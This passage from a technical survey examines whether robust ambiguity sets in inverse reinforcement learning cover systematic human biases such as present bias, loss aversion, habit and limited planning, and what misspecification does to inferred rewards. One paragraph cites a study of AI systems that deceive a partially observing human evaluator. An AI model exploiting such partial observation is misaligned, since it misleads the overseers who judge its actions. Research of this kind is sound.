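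This exception is less useful than it looks. If the reward is linear and the features capture everything the demonstrator cares about, a bias that leaves the feature averages unchanged does not lower his expected reward. Any bias that does lower it changes at least one average, so the set eventually excludes his intended behaviour.

If the features leave out something that matters, the set can cover a harmful bias without helping the learner. Suppose a driver means to stay two seconds behind the car ahead but stays only 1.2 seconds behind. A moment set built only on lane choices always contains his intended driving, but the reward learned from those features has no weight on following distance, so it can't represent the gap he wanted.

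### Present bias

The size of a real bias depends on the decision and on the distance measure the designer uses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists time-inconsistency, loss aversion, limited planning and false beliefs among the systematic ways people depart from rationality.

Time-inconsistency often takes the form of present bias, in which a person multiplies all future rewards by a factor $\beta$ below 1, on top of ordinary discounting. *Alleviating behavioral biases at job search* gives the best strategy for a model job seeker who chooses how hard to search and the lowest wage to accept, when wage offers are spread evenly between 1 and 100. Without present bias, the best effort is 56 and the lowest acceptable wage is 66. With $\beta=0.886$, the best effort falls to 54 and the lowest acceptable wage to 55.

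The two job seekers search almost equally hard, but they disagree about 11% of offers. With effort measured on a 100-point scale, a Hoeffding tolerance would be too wide to tell them apart until the record held about 4,600 choices. Recording which offers they accept and refuse would be enough to tell them apart after about 150 choices.

The human evidence doesn't reliably establish the size of the bias, or even its direction. The job search paper cites an average $\beta$ of 0.82 from a meta-study of choices about money. But Augenblick and colleagues, whose data *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* re-examines, found present bias in choices about effort and none in choices about money. One explanation is that people can borrow and save money, so their choices about it may not show when they want to consume.

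Individuals differ as well. In the Yunnan sample of *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, about half of the participants with consistent answers showed present bias about money and about 40% about health. The participants in *Task completion without commitment* tended to finish tasks at once, even when this took more effort, and the fitted model implied a bias towards the future. The paper describes such results as exceptions in the wider literature. A designer with one demonstrator can't safely assume the direction of his bias.

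### Loss aversion

A loss-averse person gives a loss $\lambda$ times the weight of an equal gain. *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* estimated an average $\lambda$ of 2.04 across 48 people, and *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* cites a meta-analysis with a range of 1.8 to 2.1.

With $\lambda=2$, a person refuses a coin toss that wins £15 or loses £10, because the loss feels like £20. Without loss aversion he would accept it and gain £2.50 on average. The bias reverses his choice whenever the possible gain is between one and two times the possible loss, and does not change his choice on other tosses.

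If 5% of the recorded gambles fall in that range, his actual choices differ from his intended ones on 5% of the record. A Hoeffding interval for his acceptance rate would still include the intended rate until the record had about 740 gambles. Under a ground metric based on average winnings, the gap looks even smaller, at about 12p per gamble. A KL ball that tracks which gamble he faced never contains his intended choices, whatever its radius, because he never accepts a gamble in that range.

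The strength of loss aversion also depends on the range of gains and losses on offer. In *Losing my loss aversion*, about three-quarters of participants were loss averse when possible gains covered a wide range and possible losses a narrow one. When the ranges were swapped, most participants gave gains more weight than losses. Collecting more choices under only one of these conditions will shrink the uncertainty set around a bias that the other condition would have reversed.

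### False beliefs, habit and limited planning

The driver never crosses the icy bridge because he thinks it is ten times more dangerous than it is, so no KL ball around his recorded routes contains a crossing. A set sized for sampling error around the dynamics does not cover his bias either. If 100 crossings by other drivers included one crash, his belief in a 10% risk would have a KL divergence of 0.144 from that record, more than seven times the 95% radius.

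*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a person compares an AI system's actions after seeing only part of what happened, and judges them by what he believes happened. If the matrix that links events to his beliefs is invertible, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant, even if those beliefs aren't fully rational. Otherwise, some rewards that explain his judgements equally well lead to worse behaviour than taking the judgements at face value. More judgements of the same kind wouldn't show which reward is right.

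Habit is a good test of the ground metric. Suppose a new road opens 300 metres from the driver's usual road and saves him five minutes, but he goes on using the old one. To contain his intended behaviour, a Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 300 metres if the metric is distance between routes, or five minutes if it is difference in travel time. A KL ball can't contain the new road at any radius, because he never takes it.

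Habit also reduces the effective sample size. If the demonstrator decided once and repeated the decision 200 times, the record contains far fewer than 200 independent choices. A designer who corrected for this would use a larger radius, which would improve the chance of covering the intended behaviour.

Demonstrations may not show that a person's planning is limited. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people drew a path on a phone screen to collect every gem on a grid without passing through the same point twice. Always moving to the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and the player had to plan between two and eight gems ahead.

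On easy puzzles, a player who looks one gem ahead can take the same path as a player who looks eight ahead. A set built from easy puzzles therefore covers the intended behaviour whatever the set's size, but it gives little information about behaviour on hard puzzles. On a hard puzzle, the two players' paths may first differ by a single turn. A distance that compares positions step by step stays small until the player who looks one gem ahead reaches a dead end.

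Planning depth also changes with experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* finds that people facing a new game rely on quick, shallow simulation. The model of expert players in the same paper, fitted to people who had played a four-in-a-row game for hours, searches about five moves ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models foresight as varying from state to state.

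### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Suppose two drivers both mean to leave a two-second gap. One leaves 1.7 seconds on half his trips and 2.3 on the rest, while the other always leaves 1.2. The table shows when each kind of set stops containing the intended behaviour, assuming the recorded trips match how each driver actually drives.

| Set around the record | Driver who errs both ways | Driver who always errs one way |
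|---|---|---|
| Moment set on the average gap | Never | When the tolerance falls below 0.8 |
| Wasserstein ball, in seconds | When the radius falls below 0.3 | When the radius falls below 0.8 |
| KL ball | Excluded from the start | Excluded from the start |

So a shrinking ball fails to cover even random mistakes. These are easier to handle because they cancel in the average, and a learner that models mistakes as random can find the intended gap even if the ball doesn't contain it. But the second driver's record looks exactly like that of a careful driver who wants a 1.2-second gap.

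Random mistakes don't always cancel out. Suppose a questionnaire has ten choices between a safe and a risky option, and the risky one is better for this person in seven. If he answers 20% of the questions wrongly at random, he picks the risky option 6.2 times on average and looks more cautious than he is. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies, found this effect in research on intelligence and risk. Lower cognitive ability seemed to go with either caution or risk-taking, depending on which option the questionnaire favoured.

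### Claims of robustness to imperfect demonstrators

Bashiri and colleagues offer their method for experts who aren't consistently optimal, but they build its moment set from whatever policy generated the demonstrations. If the average following gap is a feature, every demonstrator the adversary can propose for the 1.2-second driver also leaves 1.2 seconds on average. This protects the learner against a more erratic version of the driver, but not against the possibility that he means to leave a different gap.

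The guarantee that Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give for noisy data requires a known limit $\varepsilon_0$ on the noise. For the two-road driver, that limit would have to be at least 0.2, which would raise the radius at 1,000 choices from 0.04 to at least 0.24. Such a limit may be known for a sensor, but it isn't known for a person's bias.

For bounded rationality, they don't claim to cover the ideal decisions, because their learner then aims to predict the imperfect ones. In their simulations with linear costs, the program moved each decision in a new random direction, as far as the allowed extra cost permitted. The ball improved predictions of the ideal decisions in many of these tests, which is evidence that it can help when mistakes go in random directions.

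They treated their simulated shopper's imperfect purchases as measurement noise, but he had a consistent bias. For each purchase, the program minimised a weighted sum of the squared quantities within the allowed extra cost, which made him tend to buy too little. With 20 recorded purchases, the ball reduced the learner's loss in predicting his ideal purchases by about 17%. So a ball can help against a consistent bias when there is little data, although better predictions don't show that it contained the ideal purchases.

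When bounded rationality is the only imperfection, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues estimate the allowed extra cost $\delta$ by finding the cost function and the smallest $\delta$ for which every recorded decision is within $\delta$ of the best. This estimate can miss a consistent bias. Suppose a minute is worth £0.60 to a driver who can choose a free 30-minute road or a 20-minute road with a £4 toll. The free road costs him £18 in time and the toll road £16 in total, but he takes the free road every day out of habit. The estimate of $\delta$ is zero, because his choices are optimal for someone who values a minute at less than £0.40.

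With more data, Dong and Zeng's learner gets closer to the best predictor of people's observed decisions, including their mistakes. Snow and Krishnamurthy describe their robust estimate as a better worst-case approximation of the true utilities. They take the worst case over datasets near the noisy one, so the description holds only if those datasets include the noise-free one.

Imitation learning without ambiguity sets has similar limits. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) shows that a learner that matches the recorded distribution copies the mixture of good and bad demonstrators. If 75% of the visits to a junction come from experts who turn left and the rest from novices who turn right, the learner turns left 75% of the time. Matching the distribution gives the expert's policy only if every demonstration comes from an expert.

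*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested its method, ILDE, on demonstrations of the video game BeamRider in which a random action sometimes replaced the chosen one. ILDE scored 11,453 without random actions and 10,735 when they replaced half of the choices, while the expert scored 1,918. The test covered only one game, and the random actions favoured no particular mistake, so it did not cover a systematic bias such as always dodging too late.

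*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) assumes that human mistakes make a task look more variable than it is, so its robot looks for a consistent explanation of the demonstrations. If a teacher playing air hockey only sometimes hits the puck, the robot learns to hit it every time. This is a sensible way to remove occasional errors, but it gives the robot no reason to correct a teacher who always hits the puck too far to the left, because his demonstrations are already consistent.

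*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses consistent error most directly. It combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best performance, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Such a limit covers mistakes in any direction, including consistent ones, but someone has to declare it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of remaining rewards can only shrink as data arrive, so if one limit is too low and removes the true reward, later demonstrators can't bring it back.

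*Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) builds a set of clean distributions whose noisy versions lie near the record. In the two-road example, suppose the designer knew that the driver takes B on a quarter of the mornings when he should take A. The designer could then infer from the 60% of mornings on which he took A that he should have taken it on 80%. As the record grows, the set shrinks toward the intended behaviour if the designer has specified the noise correctly.

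### When the set does cover the bias

Relying on a set sized for sampling error is easiest to justify when there are few demonstrations. Many experiments in this field use ten or twenty, and some use fewer. With ten choices, the Hoeffding interval contained the intended behaviour 94.5% of the time, close to the stated confidence level, even though the bias was large. But this coverage comes from having little information about the driver, so the set also contains behaviour far from anything he wants.

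The general theory of Wasserstein balls can give a radius so large for long trajectories that the ball covers any bias a person could have, but then the learner learns nothing from the demonstrations. Cross-validation gives smaller, more useful radii, but it selects them for predicting what the demonstrator did, not what he intended to do.

A useful set can cover a mild bias for a long time. If the driver would take A on 62% of mornings without bias but actually takes it on 60%, the Hoeffding radius is larger than this two-point gap until he has made about 4,600 choices, which takes more than 12 years of mornings. Coverage also matters less when the bias doesn't change which action is best.

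Finally, the designer may want to predict what people do, in which case the result should include the bias. A car that shares the road with the driver who leaves a 1.2-second gap has to predict that gap. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that agents trained only by playing against copies of themselves or a population of other agents do badly with people, especially on cooperative tasks. A set around recorded behaviour is right for prediction, but it is a mistake to treat the reward learned from it as what the driver wants.

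### Why behaviour alone can't locate the intended behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the policy, and any reward can explain it, because for every reward some planner produces that policy.

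A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward for exactly the action he takes in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
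- The person gets a penalty for exactly the action he takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each needs little more than a description of the policy, which every correct explanation must contain anyway.

Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program barely longer. Every trip the 1.2-second driver will ever make fits both the explanation that he wants to avoid a collision but misjudges distances and the explanation that he wants a collision but consistently fails to cause one.

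Observing the demonstrator in more situations doesn't necessarily help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that several environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity in IRL, but their analysis fixes the model of how the demonstrator chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply when the learner infers both the reward and the behavioural model from the same data. Even a known bias can leave the reward ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats two rewards as indistinguishable when they produce the same behaviour under the assumed model.

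In the two-road example, suppose the designer assumes nothing about the bias and wants the ambiguity set to contain the intended share of mornings on road A with 95% probability. The record depends only on actual behaviour, so it looks the same whether the driver intends to take A on 5% of mornings or on 95%. Every possible share must therefore be in at least 95% of the sets that the designer's method produces. This means the sets must cover, on average, at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1, however many mornings the learner records.

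Parts of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument are less secure than the theorems. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so they must assume a reasonable one. They conjecture, but can't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of each such effect.

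People often agree about each other's intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A designer who says that the driver's bias is at most 0.25 makes such an assumption. No amount of driving data alone can justify the 0.25, but if the bound holds, an interval that extends 0.25 beyond the sampling radius on each side covers the intended 80% at every sample size.

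## How far can bias outside the set distort the inferred reward?

A bias that hardly affects imitation can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. Suppose two roads home are identical except that road A runs beside the sea for an extra kilometre. Without bias, a driver would take A on 52% of trips, but habit lowers this to 48%. MaxEnt IRL infers the reward for a kilometre of coast from the log odds of taking A. The correct value is 0.08, but the biased data give −0.08, so the driver appears to dislike the sea slightly.

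The error does little harm on these two roads. The driver's habit lowers his average reward by 0.0032 per trip, and a learner that copies him loses the same amount. But the harm would be much larger if the learner later had to choose between an inland route and one with 50 kilometres of coast. The true reward favours the coast by 4, so an unbiased driver would take it on about 98% of trips. A learner that uses the inferred reward would take it on about 2% and lose 3.9 per trip, about 1,200 times the driver's loss from his habit.

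An ambiguity set sized for sampling error only delays this mistake. The robust form of MaxEnt IRL picks the most random behaviour in the set, so it gives the coast a weight of zero as long as the set contains a 50–50 split. With a Hoeffding radius, the set excludes that split after about 4,600 trips. After 10,000 trips, the robust weight is −0.026, and the learner takes the long coastal route on only 22% of trips.

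The same four-point bias has different effects on stronger preferences:

| Share of trips on A without bias | Share with bias | True reward per kilometre | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 95% | 4.60 | 2.94 |

The error is ten times larger in the last row than in the first, but only the nearly indifferent driver's preference changes direction.

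### A bias built to mislead

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of human behaviour guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the demonstrator's actual policy and the policy the learner assumes, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

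Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles. Given a record and the learner's model, they construct a demonstrator as follows:

1. Find the reward parameters that the learner would infer from the record.
2. Choose true parameters far away from these.
3. Let the demonstrator follow the learner's model exactly, except that, if he has the chosen true parameters, he is much more likely to pick actions inside a tiny window around each recorded one.
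4. Narrow the windows until the KL divergence is as small as desired.

The recorded actions are now the most likely ones for this demonstrator, but the squared reward error is more than half its maximum.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter near 0 favours low numbers. The record contains only 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. The true parameter is near 0, but the person has a billionfold preference for numbers in a tiny window around 1. His behaviour stays close to the model only if the window is so narrow that he almost never picks from it. If it is a trillionth wide, he picks from it less than once in a thousand choices.

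Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice because it makes the demonstrator favor exactly the recorded actions while very similar actions remain improbable. But in the coastal example, an ordinary habit is enough to reverse a weak preference.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result bounds the reward error. If $\theta^*$ stands for the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the learner's model of it, then

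$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The average on the right covers the states that the demonstrator visits, and both policies use the true reward. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

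1. The learner picks the parameters whose predicted behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the actual behaviour.
2. Moving from these parameters to the true ones raises the divergence by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance.
3. The divergence at the true parameters is the error in the model, and no divergence is negative, so the squared distance is at most $2/c$ times the error in the model.

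The bound on the squared reward error is linear in the divergence, so the bound on the error shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. Reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the error bound by a factor of 10.

On the coastal roads, $c$ is about 0.25 and the divergence is 0.0032, so the bound on the error is 0.16. The actual error is also 0.16. An error that large can reverse the inferred preference, because the driver's true preference is only 0.08.

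The result needs two assumptions. The first is that the true reward alone fits the record best, which rules out both the usual ambiguity of IRL and sampling error. The second, strong log-concavity, requires $c$ to be positive. For a choice between two roads, $c$ is the share of trips on one road multiplied by the share on the other, so it falls from 0.25 when trips are split evenly to about 0.01 when a driver takes one road 99% of the time. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, no positive $c$ works for all of them.

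Hong and colleagues also give a natural case that breaks the assumption. In a small grid, moving up is best when the reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low or a high parameter.

"Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning" bounds the KL divergence for a demonstrator with false beliefs about the dynamics by $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the error in those beliefs. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, as in the paper's grid experiments, the multiplier is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities then gives a bound of 750, which is too large to be informative.

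### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues' experiments gave much smaller reward errors than this bound suggests. In three grids, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping on each move, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The reward error stayed small when the KL divergence was small. The same pattern appeared in a spacecraft landing game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

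They then recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of the landing game and trained one policy to imitate them all. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model was a mixture of this human policy and a nearly optimal one. As the share of the human policy grew, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

This is encouraging, but the test was favourable. Each step moved the model directly towards the human policy, whereas a researcher improving a model of people doesn't know which direction that is. The unknown reward was also a single number with a clear physical meaning, so the learner had few ways to be wrong.

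*Human irrationality* (2021) tested a learner that wrongly assumed its demonstrators were only randomly imperfect. This assumption harmed the inferred reward, but when the learner knew the type of irrationality, differences between types had a much smaller effect. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because he doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The learner assumes that he considered both, and concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

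### Which mistakes each model tolerates

A learner could avoid much of this harm if its model of the demonstrator were robust to his particular mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which mistakes three common models are robust to when data are unlimited. The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes that he is more likely to take an action the more reward it would lead to if he acted optimally afterwards, and a temperature sets how random his choices are. The maximum causal entropy model, which MaxEnt IRL uses, also assigns value to the randomness of his future actions.

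One test of the inferred reward is whether it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Model | Same optimal policies despite | Same ranking of all policies despite |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any errors that leave the best actions the most frequent | A wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and some errors with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
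| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing, and it can fail even without errors |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most bias. It still identifies A as the better road for the driver whose bias lowers his share of mornings on A from 80% to 60%. It fails for anyone whose most frequent action is a mistake, such as the driver with the 1.2-second gap.

The optimality model is fragile because one unexpected action can contradict it. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier bound on reward error to groups of agents. The bound adds a fixed penalty wherever the estimated policy includes an action that the true expert never takes, however rare that action is in the estimate. Sampling error can't trigger this penalty, because a record of the expert's actions contains only actions he takes. But if the learner wants the reward behind the expert's intended behaviour,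 an occasional slip can trigger it.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

A test of whether two rewards agree exactly can't distinguish a tiny disagreement from a total one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance called STARC. They object to the parameter distance in Hong and colleagues' work because it can be tiny between two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, as on the coastal roads, and huge between two rewards that agree, such as a reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000.

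The STARC distance between two rewards takes three steps to compute:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from each one only in ways that can't affect the ranking of policies, apart from scale, pick the smallest. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds payments that cancel along every route. Another moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average.
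2. Divide each result by its length.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In a single choice between two roads, two rewards that each prefer one of the roads can only be at distance 0 or 1, and the two coastal rewards are at distance 1. By Skalse and Abate's formula, perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although they describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular.

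*STARC* (2023), which introduced the distance, proves that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from optimising one reward when the other is true, both from above and below. The loss is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. When a driver is nearly indifferent, that gap is small, so a distance of 1 can mean a loss he would hardly notice until the learner uses the reward on a longer road.

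### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Skalse and Abate prove that, with this distance, no continuous model guarantees an accurate reward after even a tiny change in the observed policy. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour. As any reward and its exact opposite are both scaled towards zero, their policies become almost identical, but the distance between the rewards stays at 1.

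Setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't solve this, because a large reward can be almost all potential shaping, with only a very weak preference. The theorem would no longer apply if the designer set a minimum size for what remains after removing the shaping, but she would then be assuming that the demonstrator has strong preferences.

Errors in the discount factor are just as troublesome. Suppose a learner assumes a factor of 0.99, but the driver's is 0.98. For the learner, a reward of 990 for entering a street and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel, since $990-0.99\times1000=0$, so it can't tell whether they are part of the driver's reward. With the driver's discount factor, they add 10 to the value of the street, and amounts 100 times larger would add 1,000. The 2024 theorem shows that the standard models can't guarantee a nearly correct reward from a nearly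 correct discount factor, as Skalse and Abate had expected in their 2022 paper.

A similar problem arises with the dynamics. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a robot on a slippery floor that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two reward functions are indistinguishable on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor one favours moving right and the other favours moving left.

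These are worst cases, and many of the rewards in them are implausible. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the counterexamples, provided the true reward stays in the restricted set. If kilometres of coast are the only feature, for instance, the learner cannot represent a reward for entering a street that is cancelled on leaving it. This removes the discount problem, but the nearly indifferent driver's preference can still reverse.

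Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best reward, which most real tasks lack, and for leaving open how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the limits of both assumptions. The theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues bound the error in a small, well-determined set of parameters, while Skalse and Abate study how a reward ranks policies when almost any reward is possible.

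### When a limit on behaviour also limits the reward error

A worst-case guarantee over behaviour limits the imitation loss for every demonstrator in the set. Newer theory often gives the same kind of guarantee. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the distance between the learned and actual distributions of behaviour, but not the error in the reward. The bound tightens as the data grow, except for a term for model error, which doesn't shrink.

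Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound how badly a learned reward performs in other environments. Their learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then chooses the environment that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward where its estimate is most uncertain. For a demonstrator who fits the MaxEnt model, the loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. In their experiments, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

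If the demonstrator doesn't quite fit the model, Villin and colleagues add an error term proportional to how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal. They did not test the method on biased people.

Choosing the environment well can also reduce the effect of a bias. Suppose the driver's habit lowers his log-odds of taking the coastal road by 0.16, however long the road is. On the 50-kilometre route, the learner would infer a reward of 0.077 per kilometre, close to the true 0.08. If the bias grows with the length of the road, the longer route doesn't help.

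Together, these results suggest that a limit on behavioural error also limits reward error when five conditions hold:

- **A restricted reward:** the true reward belongs to a known family, such as weights on known features, and the demonstrations are varied enough to determine the weights.
- **A known link from reward to behaviour:** the learner has the right discount factor, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics and the options he considered. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which a mistake about the options was sometimes catastrophic.
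- **Informative choices:** the recorded behaviour would change noticeably if any weight that matters in the new task changed.
- **A limit on bias:** the designer has a justified upper limit on the gap between actual and intended behaviour.
- **A strong enough preference:** the inferred weight is larger than the error that this limit allows.

Suppose the designer knows that habit changes the driver's share of trips on A by at most four points. A recorded share of 48% then means an intended share between 44% and 52%, and a weight between −0.24 and 0.08 per kilometre. On the 50-kilometre route, the coast could be worth anything from −12 to 4, so the learner can't tell which route the driver would prefer. With a recorded share of 66%, the weight lies between 0.49 and 0.85, and the learner can safely choose the coast.

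## Can the set be enlarged or reshaped to cover bias?

A designer can make an ambiguity set cover systematic bias, but she needs information from outside the demonstrations. She can enlarge the set by a fixed amount, allow for corrupted data, build the set from models of how people make mistakes, or measure people's mistakes on tasks where she already knows the reward.

### A fixed allowance for bias

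If the designer knows that actual and intended behaviour are at most $b_0$ apart, she can add $b_0$ to the sampling radius of a Wasserstein ball, as she would for measurement noise. For the driver who intends to take road A on 80% of mornings but takes it on 60%, an allowance of 0.2 is enough, and the radius never falls below 0.2 however many mornings the learner records. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) notes that allowing for noisy data in this way keeps the radius "nontrivially large even in the big data regime".

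The allowance can make the learner worse. After 1,000 mornings, the enlarged interval for this driver runs from 36% to 84%, which includes an even split, so the robust learner tosses a coin and loses 0.5 on average against the intended behaviour. Without the allowance it would always take A and lose 0.2. The allowance helps when the bias has reversed the driver's preference. If he took A on only 45% of mornings, the ordinary learner would always take B and lose 0.8, while an allowance of 0.35 would reduce the loss to 0.5. But if the designer used 0.35 for every driver, the learner would toss a coin whenever the recorded share lay between 15% and 85%.

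Enlarging a ball also does not move its centre. The driver who leaves a 1.2-second gap means to leave two seconds, so a ball of radius 0.8 around his record includes the gap he intended. If the loss is the difference in seconds, the best learner for that ball still leaves 1.2 seconds. The larger ball therefore extends the certificate to his intended behaviour without changing how the car drives.

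Knowing the direction of a bias therefore helps more than knowing its size. If the designer knows that this driver errs only by following too closely, his intended gap lies between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds. Choosing 1.6 seconds then cuts the worst-case loss from 0.8 to 0.4. For present bias, though, studies of people disagree even about the direction.

A designer who knows exactly how the errors arise can do without a permanent allowance for them. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data* is meant for cases such as random noise added to data to protect privacy. It builds its set from the known noise, as *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* does, and its solution converges to the one for clean data. The two-road driver's recorded 60% implies an intended 80% if he takes B on a quarter of the mornings when he means to take A. But it implies 67% if that rate is 10%, and 100% if it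 is 40%, so a set built on the wrong rate shrinks onto the wrong answer.

### Corrupted data and sampling error in one set

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, build a single set for too few data, limited noise in every data point, and a small fraction of data points that are completely wrong. They point out that only the first problem fades as data accumulate. Their adversary has three moves:

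1. Shift each recorded item by any amount up to a limit.
2. Replace up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the items with anything at all.
3. Reweight the result within a KL ball of radius $r$, using the order of divergence that also lets the adversary add unrecorded outcomes.

The designer sets the limit $\alpha$ and the KL radius $r$ separately. In the lane example, the learner's loss is 1 on 40 of 100 trips. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 lets the adversary change the loss from 0 to 1 on five more trips, which raises the error rate to 45%, and an $r$ of 0.0192 then raises it to 55%. With 10,000 trips and a correspondingly smaller $r$, the worst case would be 46%, and no amount of data would bring it below 45% at this $\alpha$.

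As with a plain KL ball, the probability that the worst case understates the true loss falls roughly as $e^{-rn}$ with $n$ data points. Any method with the same guarantee must be at least as cautious. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many policies the learner can choose from. Solving the problem is about as hard as training on the loss after the first move.

Their theory doesn't require the noise to average zero or to be independent of the truth, so a consistent bias counts as noise if the designer knows a limit on it. With a limit of 0.8 seconds on each trip, the 1.2-second driver's intended gap could be anything from 0.4 to 2.0 seconds. A learner with a symmetric loss would still choose 1.2. If each second too close is penalised three times as heavily as each second too far, the best choice is 1.6, and the learner's loss against the intended behaviour is 1.2, compared with 2.4 if it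 had copied the driver. A lopsided loss can therefore partly substitute for knowing the bias's direction.

The corrupted fraction is much less useful against bias. A fifth of the two-road driver's mornings would have to change to match his intentions, so an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would cover him. But the other driver leaves too small a gap on every trip, so covering him takes an $\alpha$ of 1, and the set then contains every possible distribution.

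*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) has the same limit. It modifies the Wasserstein distance to ignore the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability that would have to move farthest. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 18 seconds to the recorded gap on 5 of 100 trips. The ordinary distance between the record and the truth is 0.9 seconds, but with $\varepsilon=0.05$ the modified distance is zero, so a small ball is enough. For the driver who always leaves 1.2 seconds, ignoring 5% of the trips reduces the distance to his intentions only from 0.8 to 0.76 seconds. The theory allows $\varepsilon$ up to 0.49, because corrupted data could outnumber good data if $\varepsilon$ exceeded half.

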